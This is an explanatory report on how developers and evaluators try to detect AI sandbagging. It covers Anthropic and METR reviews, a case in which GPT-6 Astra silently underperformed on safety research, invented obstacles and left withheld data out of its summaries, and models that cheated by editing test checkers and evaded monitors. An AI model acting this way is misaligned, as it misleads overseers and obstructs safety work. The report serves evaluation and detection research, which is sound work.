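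### Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic thought deliberate deception was very unlikely, for three reasons. It had worked hard to train Opus 4 to be reliable, and a model would probably struggle to keep sandbagging through that training. Sandbagging would also have brought Opus 4 little benefit, since its unreliability led Anthropic to use it less widely and give it less access. Finally, Opus 4 fitted a trend of gradual improvement, and it could have faked that only if its real ability had suddenly jumped.

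The trend argument is better at detecting a model that hides much of its ability than one that hides a little. Anthropic described the trend only in words, so the numbers here are hypothetical. Suppose three successive models completed 20%, 30% and 40% of a set of long tasks, and Opus 4 completed 50%. If Opus 4 could really complete 90%, reliability would have risen by 50 points in one generation instead of the usual ten, which would be hard to believe without some special cause. If it could complete 60%, the rise would be 20 points, which a good generation might achieve. The argument also misses a shortfall that grew slowly over several generations.

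Anthropic therefore needed an upper bound on how much capability could increase in one generation. In an appendix on continuity with past models, it argued that the differences between Opus 4 and its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, were moderate enough to rule out a dramatic gap in capability. The public version omits the most useful number, a rough estimate of the increase in effective compute. Effective compute is the amount of computation needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms, so it accounts for better methods as well as more hardware.

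Because that definition includes performance, the effect of sandbagging depends on how Anthropic measured performance. A model that held back on tests could hardly have affected an estimate based on pretraining loss. But if Anthropic used benchmark scores, sandbagging would have lowered the estimate and made the step from Sonnet 3.7 look smaller than it was.

Anthropic also tested Opus 4's skill at sandbagging directly, by asking it to do deliberately poor work on machine learning research tasks without a weaker monitoring model noticing. Opus 4 was about as good at this as Sonnet 3.7. Its attempts were generally either obvious enough for the monitor to catch or no worse than adequate work. Anthropic wasn't confident that it had brought out the model's full ability, and a sandbagging model would have a reason to do badly on a test of sandbagging. To do that, though, Opus 4 would have had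 to recognise the test and plan its response without using its visible reasoning, which Anthropic thought unlikely to happen reliably enough to explain the results.

Much of this case depends on Opus 4 having had similar predecessors. Anthropic acknowledged that if it had never deployed models with a similar architecture, training process and scale, it would be "somewhat more concerned about sandbagging" and would hope to rely more on evidence from the model's internal activity.

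Anthropic also listed discoveries that would cast doubt on its conclusions. One was that the model's apparent capabilities were "dramatically lower than would be expected" from its scale, its training method and its performance earlier in training. This is a residual test stated without numbers, and it uses both compute and checkpoints. Anthropic gave the example of a model whose ability on potentially risky agent tasks peaks early in fine-tuning and then slowly declines for no clear reason. Anthropic said it would probably investigate whether such a model was intentionally sandbagging. If it found no ordinary explanation, it said, it might revise its safety case, with larger revisions for larger gaps.

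The example doesn't cover a model that began to hold back while its skill was still growing, because its scores might never peak.

### METR's objections

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees that catastrophic sabotage risk from Opus 4 was low and that the model was unreliable on highly complex tasks. But it disputes two of Anthropic's reasons for dismissing sandbagging.

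METR pointed out that Anthropic hadn't described how it trained its models to be more reliable. If that training had concentrated on short tasks, a model could still have sandbagged on long ones. METR also thought a misaligned model might well benefit from looking weak. It could avoid alerting researchers to its abilities, or mislead them about longer-term trends, while it waited for larger models or better opportunities for sabotage. Apollo Research had already found that an early version of Opus 4 could deliberately underperform when a high score seemed likely to lead to its withdrawal.

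METR didn't directly challenge the trend argument, but its point about motive weakens that argument, because a model that wanted to mislead researchers about the trend would aim for scores that fit the trend. The argument then depends almost entirely on how unlikely a sudden jump in ability is.

METR classed both objections as minor, meaning very unlikely to change the overall conclusion. It also complained that Anthropic hadn't explained how much weight it gave to formal evaluations, informal tests and continuity. Without that explanation, a reader can't tell how much of the case would still hold if Opus 4 were less similar to its predecessors than Anthropic believed.

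Ordinary testing may also have underestimated the model. METR thought it plausible that a very expensive harness, such as one that takes a vote among 1,000 attempts, could make Opus 4 reliable on many software tasks that take at least an hour of independent work. If so, the model was underperforming in Anthropic's tests by the broad definition, without concealing anything. METR didn't think this would make it dangerous, partly because such a harness would be too expensive to be practical.

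METR saw the text that Anthropic had removed from the public version and asked how the company had calculated the increase in effective compute. Anthropic first shared a little information about its method, and later gave details on how it had estimated the contribution of better methods and whether Opus 4's final SWE-Bench score was consistent with extrapolations from early in RL.

That SWE-Bench extrapolation gave an expected score based on the model's own earlier checkpoints. But neither company published the prediction, its margin of error or the result, and METR couldn't directly verify the effective compute estimates. If the model had been holding back since the start of RL, the extrapolation would also have been too low. METR recommended that Anthropic predict performance in advance more often, to calibrate its expectations and reveal surprises.

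### What METR asks developers to confirm

An outside evaluator can't check most of the innocent explanations for a low score without the developer's help. METR therefore sends the developer an assurance checklist, a set of assumptions to confirm or deny with a brief explanation. The table lists several items from the checklist METR sent to Anthropic and the problem each one addresses.

| Assumption to confirm | Problem it addresses |
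|---|---|
| No training aimed at silently reducing abilities relevant to the safety thresholds | The developer weakened the model on purpose |
| No sandbagging, or reasoning about how to do badly, at any point in training, with monitoring that should have detected it | The model held back, perhaps from an early checkpoint |
| METR's access is good enough to match the best performance seen inside the company | Weak elicitation |
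| No abilities that appear only with tools, formats or settings METR lacks | A poor harness |
| METR sees the raw reasoning, and the developer did not train it to look innocent | Misleading transcripts |
| No known reason why evaluation results would be especially misleading | Anything else the developer knows about |

The answers would let METR estimate more accurately how likely each possible cause of a shortfall is. They are less useful for finding a shortfall, because the checklist has no question about the score the developer had expected.

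METR confirmed that Anthropic completed the checklist but couldn't publish the answers. To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them. By the time of the review it had interviewed only one, whose beliefs were broadly consistent with Anthropic's answers.

Anthropic had to correct at least one of its answers. It first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Such pressure matters for sandbagging because a model that has learned to leave incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning could plan to underperform without evaluators seeing the plan. The episode also shows that a developer answering in good faith can be wrong about its own training.

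METR used a similar checklist with OpenAI when evaluating GPT-5 and also sought assurances for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later OpenAI coding model. METR mainly measured each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. METR used results on other benchmarks to check whether the horizon was plausible. If a model did much better on those benchmarks than its horizon implied, METR would have reason to suspect a problem with its own tasks, its elicitation or the model's effort.

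The benchmark check can't reveal a model that lowers all its scores together. To look for one, METR has to rely on the developer to share what it knows about training compute and earlier checkpoints.

### The shorter argument for Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, gives sandbagging much less space, with a two-sentence section on whether it could distort the picture of the model's abilities. According to the report, Anthropic had trained Opus 4.6 to do well on mathematics and software tasks like those in its capability evaluations, so the model was unlikely to be able to sandbag on them. This is more specific than the training argument for Opus 4, and it partly answers METR's objection because the training tasks resembled the test tasks. The section doesn't use the trend argument.

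Anthropic conceded that sandbagging was harder to rule out on tests of sabotage skill. Training for good performance gives little reassurance there, since a developer has no reason to train a model to be a good saboteur. Anthropic relied instead on its reasons for thinking the model had no dangerous goals, including its experience with the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5.

In the Opus 4 report, Anthropic used continuity to argue that the model's measured unreliability was real. In the Opus 4.6 report, it used continuity to argue that the model probably had no dangerous goals, and so probably had no reason to underperform on purpose. Anthropic warned that the second argument was "not a fully general form of argument". It requires that the predecessor had similar training, was not dramatically less capable, and showed no serious warning signs despite wide use and active searches for them.

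An argument about a model's goals helps only if the developer can detect bad goals, and sandbagging is especially hard to detect. Anthropic had earlier tested its automated auditing method on ten versions of an older Claude model, each instructed to behave oddly in some way. The method identified seven, and one of the three it missed was passively holding back on research, which Anthropic said could be confused with ordinary weakness.

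METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) does not object to the two sentences on sandbagging, but METR questioned the comparison with Opus 4.5. It concluded that the two models might be too different for Opus 4.5's good behaviour to provide strong assurance about Opus 4.6. It based this on private information about the changes in scale and training, its own time-horizon measurements, and results from unreleased evaluations. METR again called the issue minor and agreed that the overall risk was very low.

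METR had a more serious complaint about the evidence for what Opus 4.6 couldn't do. Most of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research ability were saturated, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. In their final answers, none thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. But METR noted that five had originally said this was likely or already possible, and had changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them.

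In one respect, a survey is harder for a sandbagging model to distort than a benchmark, because employees can draw on ordinary work, where a model that underperforms only when it recognises a test would show its real ability. They may still misjudge that ability. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites METR's earlier research on the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to similar surveys.

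The Opus 4.6 evaluations also include an example of weak elicitation. In kernel optimisation, a model tries to speed up small, heavily used pieces of code. Anthropic had set a threshold of a 300-fold speed-up, which it considered equivalent to 40 hours of expert work. Opus 4.6 fell below the threshold in the standard setup but reached 427-fold with a new harness, more than double its standard result. A trend through earlier models' scores in the standard setup would not have revealed this gap.

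METR said it was more confident in its conclusion because the public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of ability. Outside users try many prompts and tools that the developer didn't think of, so they may well reveal a hidden skill in programming. They are less likely to reveal a narrow dangerous skill, and this evidence comes only after the developer has decided to release the model.

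### Continuity as models improve faster

Anthropic has given continuity less weight as the differences between successive models have grown. Its *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's models as a whole, kept the sections on sandbagging and continuity for Opus 4.6. Two months later, its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assessed Claude Mythos Preview, which differed more from its predecessor than earlier releases had from theirs. Anthropic now gave "less overall weight" to continuity but still counted it as some evidence against dangerous goals.

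Outside commentators were more critical of the argument. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* calls it weak, and Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Claude Mythos the System Card* objects to using continuity arguments at all, especially for this model.

Anthropic was writing about the model's goals, but larger jumps in ability between models also make comparing their scores less reliable. The case for Opus 4 assumed that models rarely make sudden jumps in ability, and Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump. That jump was visible, so it doesn't show that any model has hidden one, but it makes a large hidden gain less implausible than it was in 2025.

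Larger steps between models also make the expected score less certain. Suppose a new model usually gains ten points on a test, with a standard error of three points. A ten-point shortfall would be 3.3 standard errors. If a much larger model should gain 30 points and the standard error grows in proportion to nine points, the same shortfall is only 1.1 standard errors, and the developer could no longer distinguish it from ordinary prediction error.

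Saturated tests cause a different problem, because a strong model and a much stronger one would both have a residual near zero. In August 2026, Anthropic assessed an unreleased model that it called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company was less confident in one of its assessments than in earlier risk reports because its most concrete task-based evaluations no longer captured increases in capability.

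Anthropic also seems to have changed its mind about whether a model would have a motive to sandbag. For Opus 4, it had argued that sandbagging would serve few strategic ends. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes a 2026 risk report, apparently the August one, in which Anthropic accepted that a misaligned model might lower its performance to improve its chances of deployment or to reduce monitoring. This is close to what METR had argued the year before. Anthropic also said that a model might underperform because it was reluctant to behave dishonestly. A low score on a test of deception could then come from good values, and a comparison with earlier models wouldn't distinguish this from a concealed skill.

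Anthropic added that models might recognise evaluations more often than researchers believed. Kumari reports that the company planned to make its tests more realistic while keeping evidence that doesn't depend on them, such as monitoring models in use. Around the same time, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to incidents where models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations, and did not mention any unexplained shortfall in scores.

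### When evaluators cannot agree on the observed score

A residual is the difference between a model's observed and expected scores, but METR couldn't settle on an observed score for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In June 2026, it estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated.

Cheating can change a model's score substantially, depending on how the evaluator counts it. Suppose a model attempts 100 long tasks. It solves 40 honestly, fails 30, and passes the other 30 by exploiting a flaw in the test, such as editing the program that checks its answer. The score is 40% if the evaluator counts cheating as failure, 70% if they count it as success, and 57% if they leave those tasks out. Leaving them out can still bias the score, because a model may be more likely to cheat on the tasks it finds hardest.

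Time horizons have tended to grow exponentially, so it makes sense to measure their residuals in doublings:

residual in doublings = log₂(observed horizon/expected horizon)

If the trend had predicted 24 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol (an illustrative figure), the lowest estimate would be about 1.1 doublings below the trend, the middle estimate 1.6 doublings above it, and the highest at least 3.5 above it. An evaluator could therefore report a shortfall, a modest gain or a very large gain from the same runs. The spurious failures that may have shortened GPT-5's measured horizon account for less than a quarter of a doubling.

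When a model cheats on a task, the run gives no direct evidence of whether it could have solved the task honestly. Counting the run as a failure understates the model's ability if it could have, and counting it as a success overstates its ability if it couldn't have. A model that cheats on a task it could have solved honestly has underperformed in the broad sense, without trying to look weak. To test whether it could have, an evaluator would have to remove the flaw that allowed the cheating and run the task again.

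Evaluators need to check the reference models for cheating in the same way as the model being judged, or a change in cheating will look like a change in ability. METR found five cheating runs while measuring the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 and 19 for Opus 4.6. It used different infrastructure and different cheating-detection procedures for the two models, so it couldn't say exactly how much of the increase was real.

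### Predictions with numbers

All these assessments are qualitative judgements about whether a model's results fit those of earlier models. Neither Anthropic nor METR appears to have published a prediction interval for a model's score in advance and then used it to check for sandbagging. OpenAI came closer when it registered forecasts for GPT-4, but it did so to show that performance was predictable, not to test for sandbagging.

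Anthropic's risk reports set numerical thresholds for other conditions, mostly to guard against a model that is stronger than expected. Anthropic would need to revisit its conclusions for Opus 4 if a new method cut the model's failure rate on a sabotage test by more than half, or if a later model had five times as much RL or an equivalent increase in pretraining. The Opus 4.6 report adds another condition, a score above 60% on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a harmful side task without being caught. For a model that is weaker than expected, both reports have only the phrase "dramatically lower", so Anthropic would have to decide what counts as dramatic after seeing the score.

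Developers have the information to be more precise. Anthropic had already extrapolated Opus 4's SWE-Bench score from early in RL. It could, for example, have recorded a forecast of 70%, with a 90% interval from 64% to 76%, and a plan to check the harness and retest with better elicitation if the score fell below 64%. It would have to base the interval on the errors of earlier, similar extrapolations, and one model in twenty would fall below it by chance. A developer that considers such forecasts commercially sensitive could give them to an outside reviewer before the test, since METR already receives unredacted reports and agrees to keep their details private.

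## Dips seen in released models and what explained them

In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, did worse on coding tasks that looked like AI safety research than on nearly identical tasks that looked like research into making AI more capable. OpenAI's researchers noticed the shortfall because the model kept hindering their work. No forecast had revealed it.

### Complaints about GPT-6 Astra

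OpenAI first learned of the problem on 20 August, two weeks before it began releasing the model, according to ITHome, a Chinese technology news site. Researchers had complained that on safety tasks Astra added unnecessary prerequisites, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had created itself. One researcher's project to evaluate sabotage by AI models made no progress for days with Astra, then moved quickly once the researcher switched to a different model.

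*GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's findings that, in most of these sessions, Astra's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform and OpenAI's automated monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment. This makes it harder to interpret OpenAI's launch claim that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A model can receive fewer flags by behaving better or by misbehaving in ways the monitors don't recognise, and Astra may have done both.

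OpenAI described eight examples, according to Inc. Russia, a business news site. In one, researchers were training a model to evade monitoring, and Astra held back a bug fix because the fix might have helped the experiment continue. In another, a researcher asked Astra to export data that included a grading model's reasoning. Astra left the reasoning out and chose not to mention this in its summary. If Astra had refused openly, the researchers would have known what was missing. Instead, they could have concluded that a method didn't work when Astra had never properly tried it.

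### Matched tasks, a sibling and checkpoints

To measure the effect, OpenAI built pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. It changed only the variable and function names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like capabilities research. A rubric hidden from the model listed the items a full solution would include. Astra completed about 10% of the items in the safety versions and about 16% in the capabilities versions, which is roughly 40% fewer in the safety versions.

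The capabilities score acts as the expected score here, and it is an unusually close reference because it comes from the same model and the same code. The rewording could still have made the safety versions harder by accident, perhaps through less helpful variable names. GPT-5.6 Sol makes that unlikely, since it showed essentially no gap on the same pairs. Subtracting the sibling's gap from Astra's leaves the part that is particular to Astra:

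(10 − 16) − (about 0) = about −6 points

Sol's score on the safety versions alone would have been much less informative, because a newer model can hold back and still beat its predecessor.

OpenAI also ran the comparison on checkpoints from Astra's RL training. The gap was close to zero at the start and grew to six points by the end. A developer who looked only for falls in the safety score could have missed this, because that score may have been rising too, only more slowly.

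### What the model's reasoning accounted for

OpenAI then removed three kinds of run from the comparison, one after another, to see how much of the gap each explained. ITHome reported the results.

| Runs in the comparison | Gap between capabilities and safety versions |
|---|---|
| All runs | 6 points |
| Without explicit refusals | 5 points |
| Also without stated decisions to withhold help | 4.7 points |
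| Also without any expression of ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

Open refusals accounted for about one point of the gap, and runs in which Astra wrote that it would withhold help accounted for only another 0.3 points. An evaluator who only searched the reasoning for such statements would therefore have left most of the gap unexplained. The gap nearly disappeared only when OpenAI removed every run in which Astra expressed even a brief ethical doubt.

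This last result links doubt to poor performance but doesn't prove that one caused the other. Astra may have expressed doubts mainly about tasks it already found difficult, or in long runs where it was already stuck. Because the safety versions would raise more doubts, removing those runs would take more of the difficult tasks out of the safety set than out of the capabilities set. The gap would then shrink even if doubt had no effect on performance.

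OpenAI found the same tendency in its employees' everyday use of Codex, its coding agent.

| Astra's behaviour in everyday use | Safety and alignment requests | Capabilities requests |
|---|---|---|
| Decided in its reasoning to withhold help without telling the user | 0.25% | 0.11% |
| Refused explicitly | 1.63% | 0.56% |
| Expressed ethical doubt in its reasoning | 7.9% | 2.9% |

All three were between two and three times as common in safety work. These requests weren't matched, so part of the difference may come from what safety researchers ask for. OpenAI treats the 0.25% as a possible lower bound, since the coding test suggests that Astra often did less without saying it had decided to. Astra also sometimes held back on capabilities work (the 0.11%), so even the 16% used as its expected score may have been a little too low.

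### The search for a cause in training

One of the two leads ITHome reports was a grader, a system that scores the model's attempts during RL. On certain tests, it scored covert withholding higher than an open refusal or a complete solution, so it could have taught Astra to do less work without saying so. OpenAI couldn't establish that the grader was the direct cause.

The other lead was a set of examples used for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers. After training on this dataset, the model was much more likely to invent permission restrictions and to stop work for supposed safety reasons. Further experiments did not show that the dataset alone could account for Astra's behaviour.

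OpenAI then tried to undo the dataset's effect by calculating how training on it had changed the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and subtracting that change from the finished Astra. The edited model completed more of the safety tasks, and the gap between the two framings disappeared. This is good evidence that Astra already had the ability, because subtracting a weight change is unlikely to teach a model to program. It is weaker evidence that the dataset was the cause, because the subtraction may have reduced Astra's caution in general, including caution it had learned elsewhere. Both leads would fit if the habit began with the dataset and the grader then strengthened it, but OpenAI hasn't shown that this happened.

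### Over-caution or strategy

OpenAI considers over-caution the simplest explanation. Safety researchers often collect prompts that defeat safeguards or train models to misbehave, so their requests can look harmful. On this view, Astra treats the work as suspicious and does less of it instead of refusing. When OpenAI added an instruction to be careful, the gap grew by half. Over-caution should produce this result, but the instruction would give a model trying to obstruct safety research no obvious reason to hold back more.

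OpenAI also searched a large number of reasoning records and found no sign that Astra was following a plan to hide its abilities, influence decisions about its deployment or obstruct safety research. But it couldn't rule out motives that the model never wrote down. OpenAI also admits in Astra's system card, as quoted by Transformer, that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it," which is a reason not to rely heavily on this search.

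Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said around the launch that he was very worried Astra was sandbagging on safety tasks it didn't like. In November he said that over-caution was a simpler explanation and that OpenAI had no evidence the model was acting strategically. He also warned that covert underperformance could slow safety research whatever the motive, and that misalignment might become harder to detect as developers train away its visible forms.

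Mowshowitz collected several alarmed reactions. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called the finding "terrifying if true" and asked the company to investigate further. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute took the surprise as a sign that developers don't know what is going on inside their models, and as a reason not to let AI systems start improving themselves. Mowshowitz thinks silently doing worse on safety research may be the most fundamentally misaligned thing a model could do, because a misaligned model could help produce a misaligned successor that way.

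Most of these objections would stand even if the explanation is over-caution. A safety researcher who relies on Astra gets the same incomplete work either way. The motive matters more for predicting what the model will do next. Rewarding open refusals might correct an over-cautious model, while a strategic one could learn to express fewer doubts and keep underperforming. Astra's behaviour probably counts as sandbagging under the broad definition, which only requires a model to conceal what it can do, but nothing OpenAI has published shows that the behaviour was strategic.

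### Whether a compute curve would have caught it

A scaling curve would probably have missed the gap. Suppose the test had 400 independent rubric items and the curve correctly predicted an expected score of 16%. The sampling error would be 1.8 points. Combined with the 5-point curve error from the programming example, this gives the residual a standard error of 5.3 points, so a six-point shortfall is only 1.1 standard errors. The curve is flatter near the bottom, which reduces the curve error to about 3.2 points and raises the shortfall to 1.6 standard errors, still just inside the 90% prediction interval.

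The low scores made the problem harder to see. Ability and score are related by an S-shaped curve, so the loss of ability that lowers a score from 16% to 10% would lower a score of 70% to about 58%. In the programming example, a 12-point shortfall at that level would be about 2.2 standard errors, enough to prompt an investigation. The problem would have been even harder to see in a broader benchmark where only one task in ten looked like safety research, because Astra's overall score would have been only 0.6 points lower.

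OpenAI caught the problem because its researchers had noticed which kind of work was going badly, so they could build a test that varied only the kind of work. An evaluator without such complaints would have had to guess that the word "safety" mattered.

### When the test or the servers change

Released models have also appeared to get worse when their ability may not have changed. In July 2023, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. Accuracy on questions about whether a number was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers took the paper as confirmation that GPT-4 was getting worse.

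Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the paper's results showed a change in behaviour rather than a loss of ability. Every number in the test was prime. The March version tended to answer "prime" and the June version "not prime", so the scores mostly reflected a change in the default answer. On the programming problems, the June version had started putting formatting marks around its code. The test ran the whole answer as code, so the marks caused errors even when the code was correct.

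Their objection explains most of the collapse on prime numbers, but perhaps not all of it. When Chen and colleagues later added numbers that weren't prime, the March version scored 84% and the June version 51%, which is about chance. They attributed part of the remaining difference to the June version being less willing to reason step by step when asked. This is an elicitation problem that a different prompt might have fixed.

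The harness can affect a model's score more than a new generation of models does. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit. On 3 September 2026, the foundation reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the benchmark with the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, and 99.9% with a second harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its working context. OpenAI cited a score of 99% in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

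The higher score is better evidence of what Astra can do, but the lower one is better for comparing it with other companies' models. Mixing the two would produce a false residual. For example, if OpenAI's next model scored 85% with the Standard harness, that would look like a 15-point dip from 99.9%, even though the model had improved by 22 points under the same conditions.

A model can also do worse because of faults in the systems that run it. In September 2025, after weeks of complaints about Claude, Anthropic published *A postmortem of three recent issues*. One fault sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. A second, a configuration error, occasionally made the model produce characters from the wrong language, such as Thai in an answer to an English question. The third was a compiler bug, exposed by a change to the code that selects each token. Anthropic said it never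 lowers a model's quality because of demand or server load.

The routing fault affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, but 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. Suppose a model normally solves 70% of a set of problems and a misrouted request is half as likely to succeed. The score would fall by about 0.3 points at the lower rate and 5.6 at the higher one, so the size of the dip would depend on when the evaluator ran the test. Follow-up requests also tended to go to the same server, so almost all of the requests in a long agent task could be misrouted.

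Anthropic's routine evaluations didn't detect the problems users were noticing, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. An average score can stay close to the trend while some users get much worse results. In the Astra case too, people doing ordinary work noticed the problem before any benchmark showed it.

### A dip in biology scores

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra. In his review of the card, Mowshowitz notes that the new model did slightly worse on the tests OpenAI uses for its "High" level of biological risk and made a little progress on those for the more serious "Critical" level. He suspects that the model recognised it was being evaluated and, consciously or not, was less inclined to do well. He has some grounds for this, because OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs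 of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests.

SecureBio, an independent biosecurity group, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release and compared it with GPT-6 Astra. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives these results, with refused answers excluded from the four knowledge tests.

| Test | GPT-6.2 Astra compared with GPT-6 Astra |
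|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | About 61%, roughly 3 points higher |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Modestly higher |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Lower |
| World-Class Biology (highly specialised knowledge) | Lower |
| Advanced Screening Evasion (getting past DNA synthesis checks) | 69.8%, down from 72.8% |

These differences don't match what one would expect from a model hiding dangerous skills. The score rose in virology, one of the more sensitive subjects, and fell in general molecular biology. A three-point change is also small, since the difference between two models' scores has a standard error of about 3.2 points when both score near 70% on 400 independent items.

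The expected gain may also have been small. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* emphasises professional work, coding and computer use, along with better results from fewer output tokens. It gives no reason to expect much higher biology scores. If the model also wrote less when answering biology questions, the shorter reasoning may have lowered its score by a few points.

Partial refusals are another possible explanation. On the screening test, SecureBio sometimes saw GPT-6.2 Astra replace a dangerous DNA sequence with a harmless one and then continue to help. Excluding refusals doesn't correct for these substitutions, which are a milder version of what GPT-6 Astra did to OpenAI's safety researchers.

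Other evaluators disagreed about how far the model had advanced. According to Mowshowitz, Sequitur Research found large improvements when it had the model carry out simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms. But two experts in pandemic science judged the model weak at devising new biological threats. OpenAI's description, quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), says the experts used a version without safeguards and were told to give it minimal, open-ended prompts, to imitate an attacker who lacks specialised knowledge. Although this is a fair way to study such an attacker, it is poorly suited to finding the limit of the model's ability.

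GPT-6.2 is clearly capable in some areas of biology. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports laboratory tests in which proteins based on its designs showed evidence of binding to five targets. Comparing the model's good results on harmless biology with its poor results on dangerous biology doesn't isolate the effect of danger, because designing a protein, running an experiment and imagining a weapon are different skills. A test like OpenAI's matched coding tasks would isolate it, if it posed the same biological problem in a harmless and a dangerous setting and gave both versions to GPT-6.2 and GPT-6 Astra. Without such a test, chance, different training priorities and partial refusals are all more likely explanations than strategic sandbagging.

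### An order of checks

An evaluator who finds a dip can start with the causes that are easiest to check and most often responsible. Several small causes may also add up. Suppose a model scores 60% when a close sibling's results predict 70%, with a standard error of 2.7 points. If corrected scoring recovers two points, a better harness recovers three and excluding refusals recovers one, the remaining shortfall of four points is only 1.5 standard errors. The evaluator has to apply every correction to the sibling too, because correcting only the model that looks bad would make real dips disappear along with false ones.

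1. Check the scoring. Read a sample of the answers marked wrong, looking for correct answers in an unexpected format and mistakes in the answer key. Make sure the published scores are still current, too. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, reported the day after Astra's launch that OpenAI had raised some of the model's published results and was still changing others.

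2. Run the new model and a reference model in the same harness, with the same tools, reasoning budget and number of attempts. If a better harness raises both scores equally, the gap between them is real, although both models had been underperforming.

3. Calculate the gap with and without refusals. Then look for answers that omit or replace part of what the task asked for, and test a helpful-only version if the developer has one.

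4. Repeat the test on another day and, if possible, through another company's servers. Ask the developer about any faults at the time of the original run.

5. Ask what changed in training, and have the developer test earlier checkpoints. A fall during training can have an innocent cause, such as forgetting. If the dip affects one kind of task, the developer should track that task against a matched one.

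6. Test for intent. Present the same task with different consequences for a high score, or with wording that makes it look more or less dangerous.

The two variations in the last check need separate tests, because over-caution and strategy can both make a model do worse on dangerous-looking work. An over-cautious model should hold back when a task looks harmful, even if nothing depends on the score, while a strategic one should hold back when a high score would have bad consequences for it, even if the task looks harmless. OpenAI's matched tasks varied only how harmful the task looked. A null result would be weaker evidence than a clear difference, because a strategic model might disbelieve the stated consequences, or recognise the comparison and perform equally in every version.
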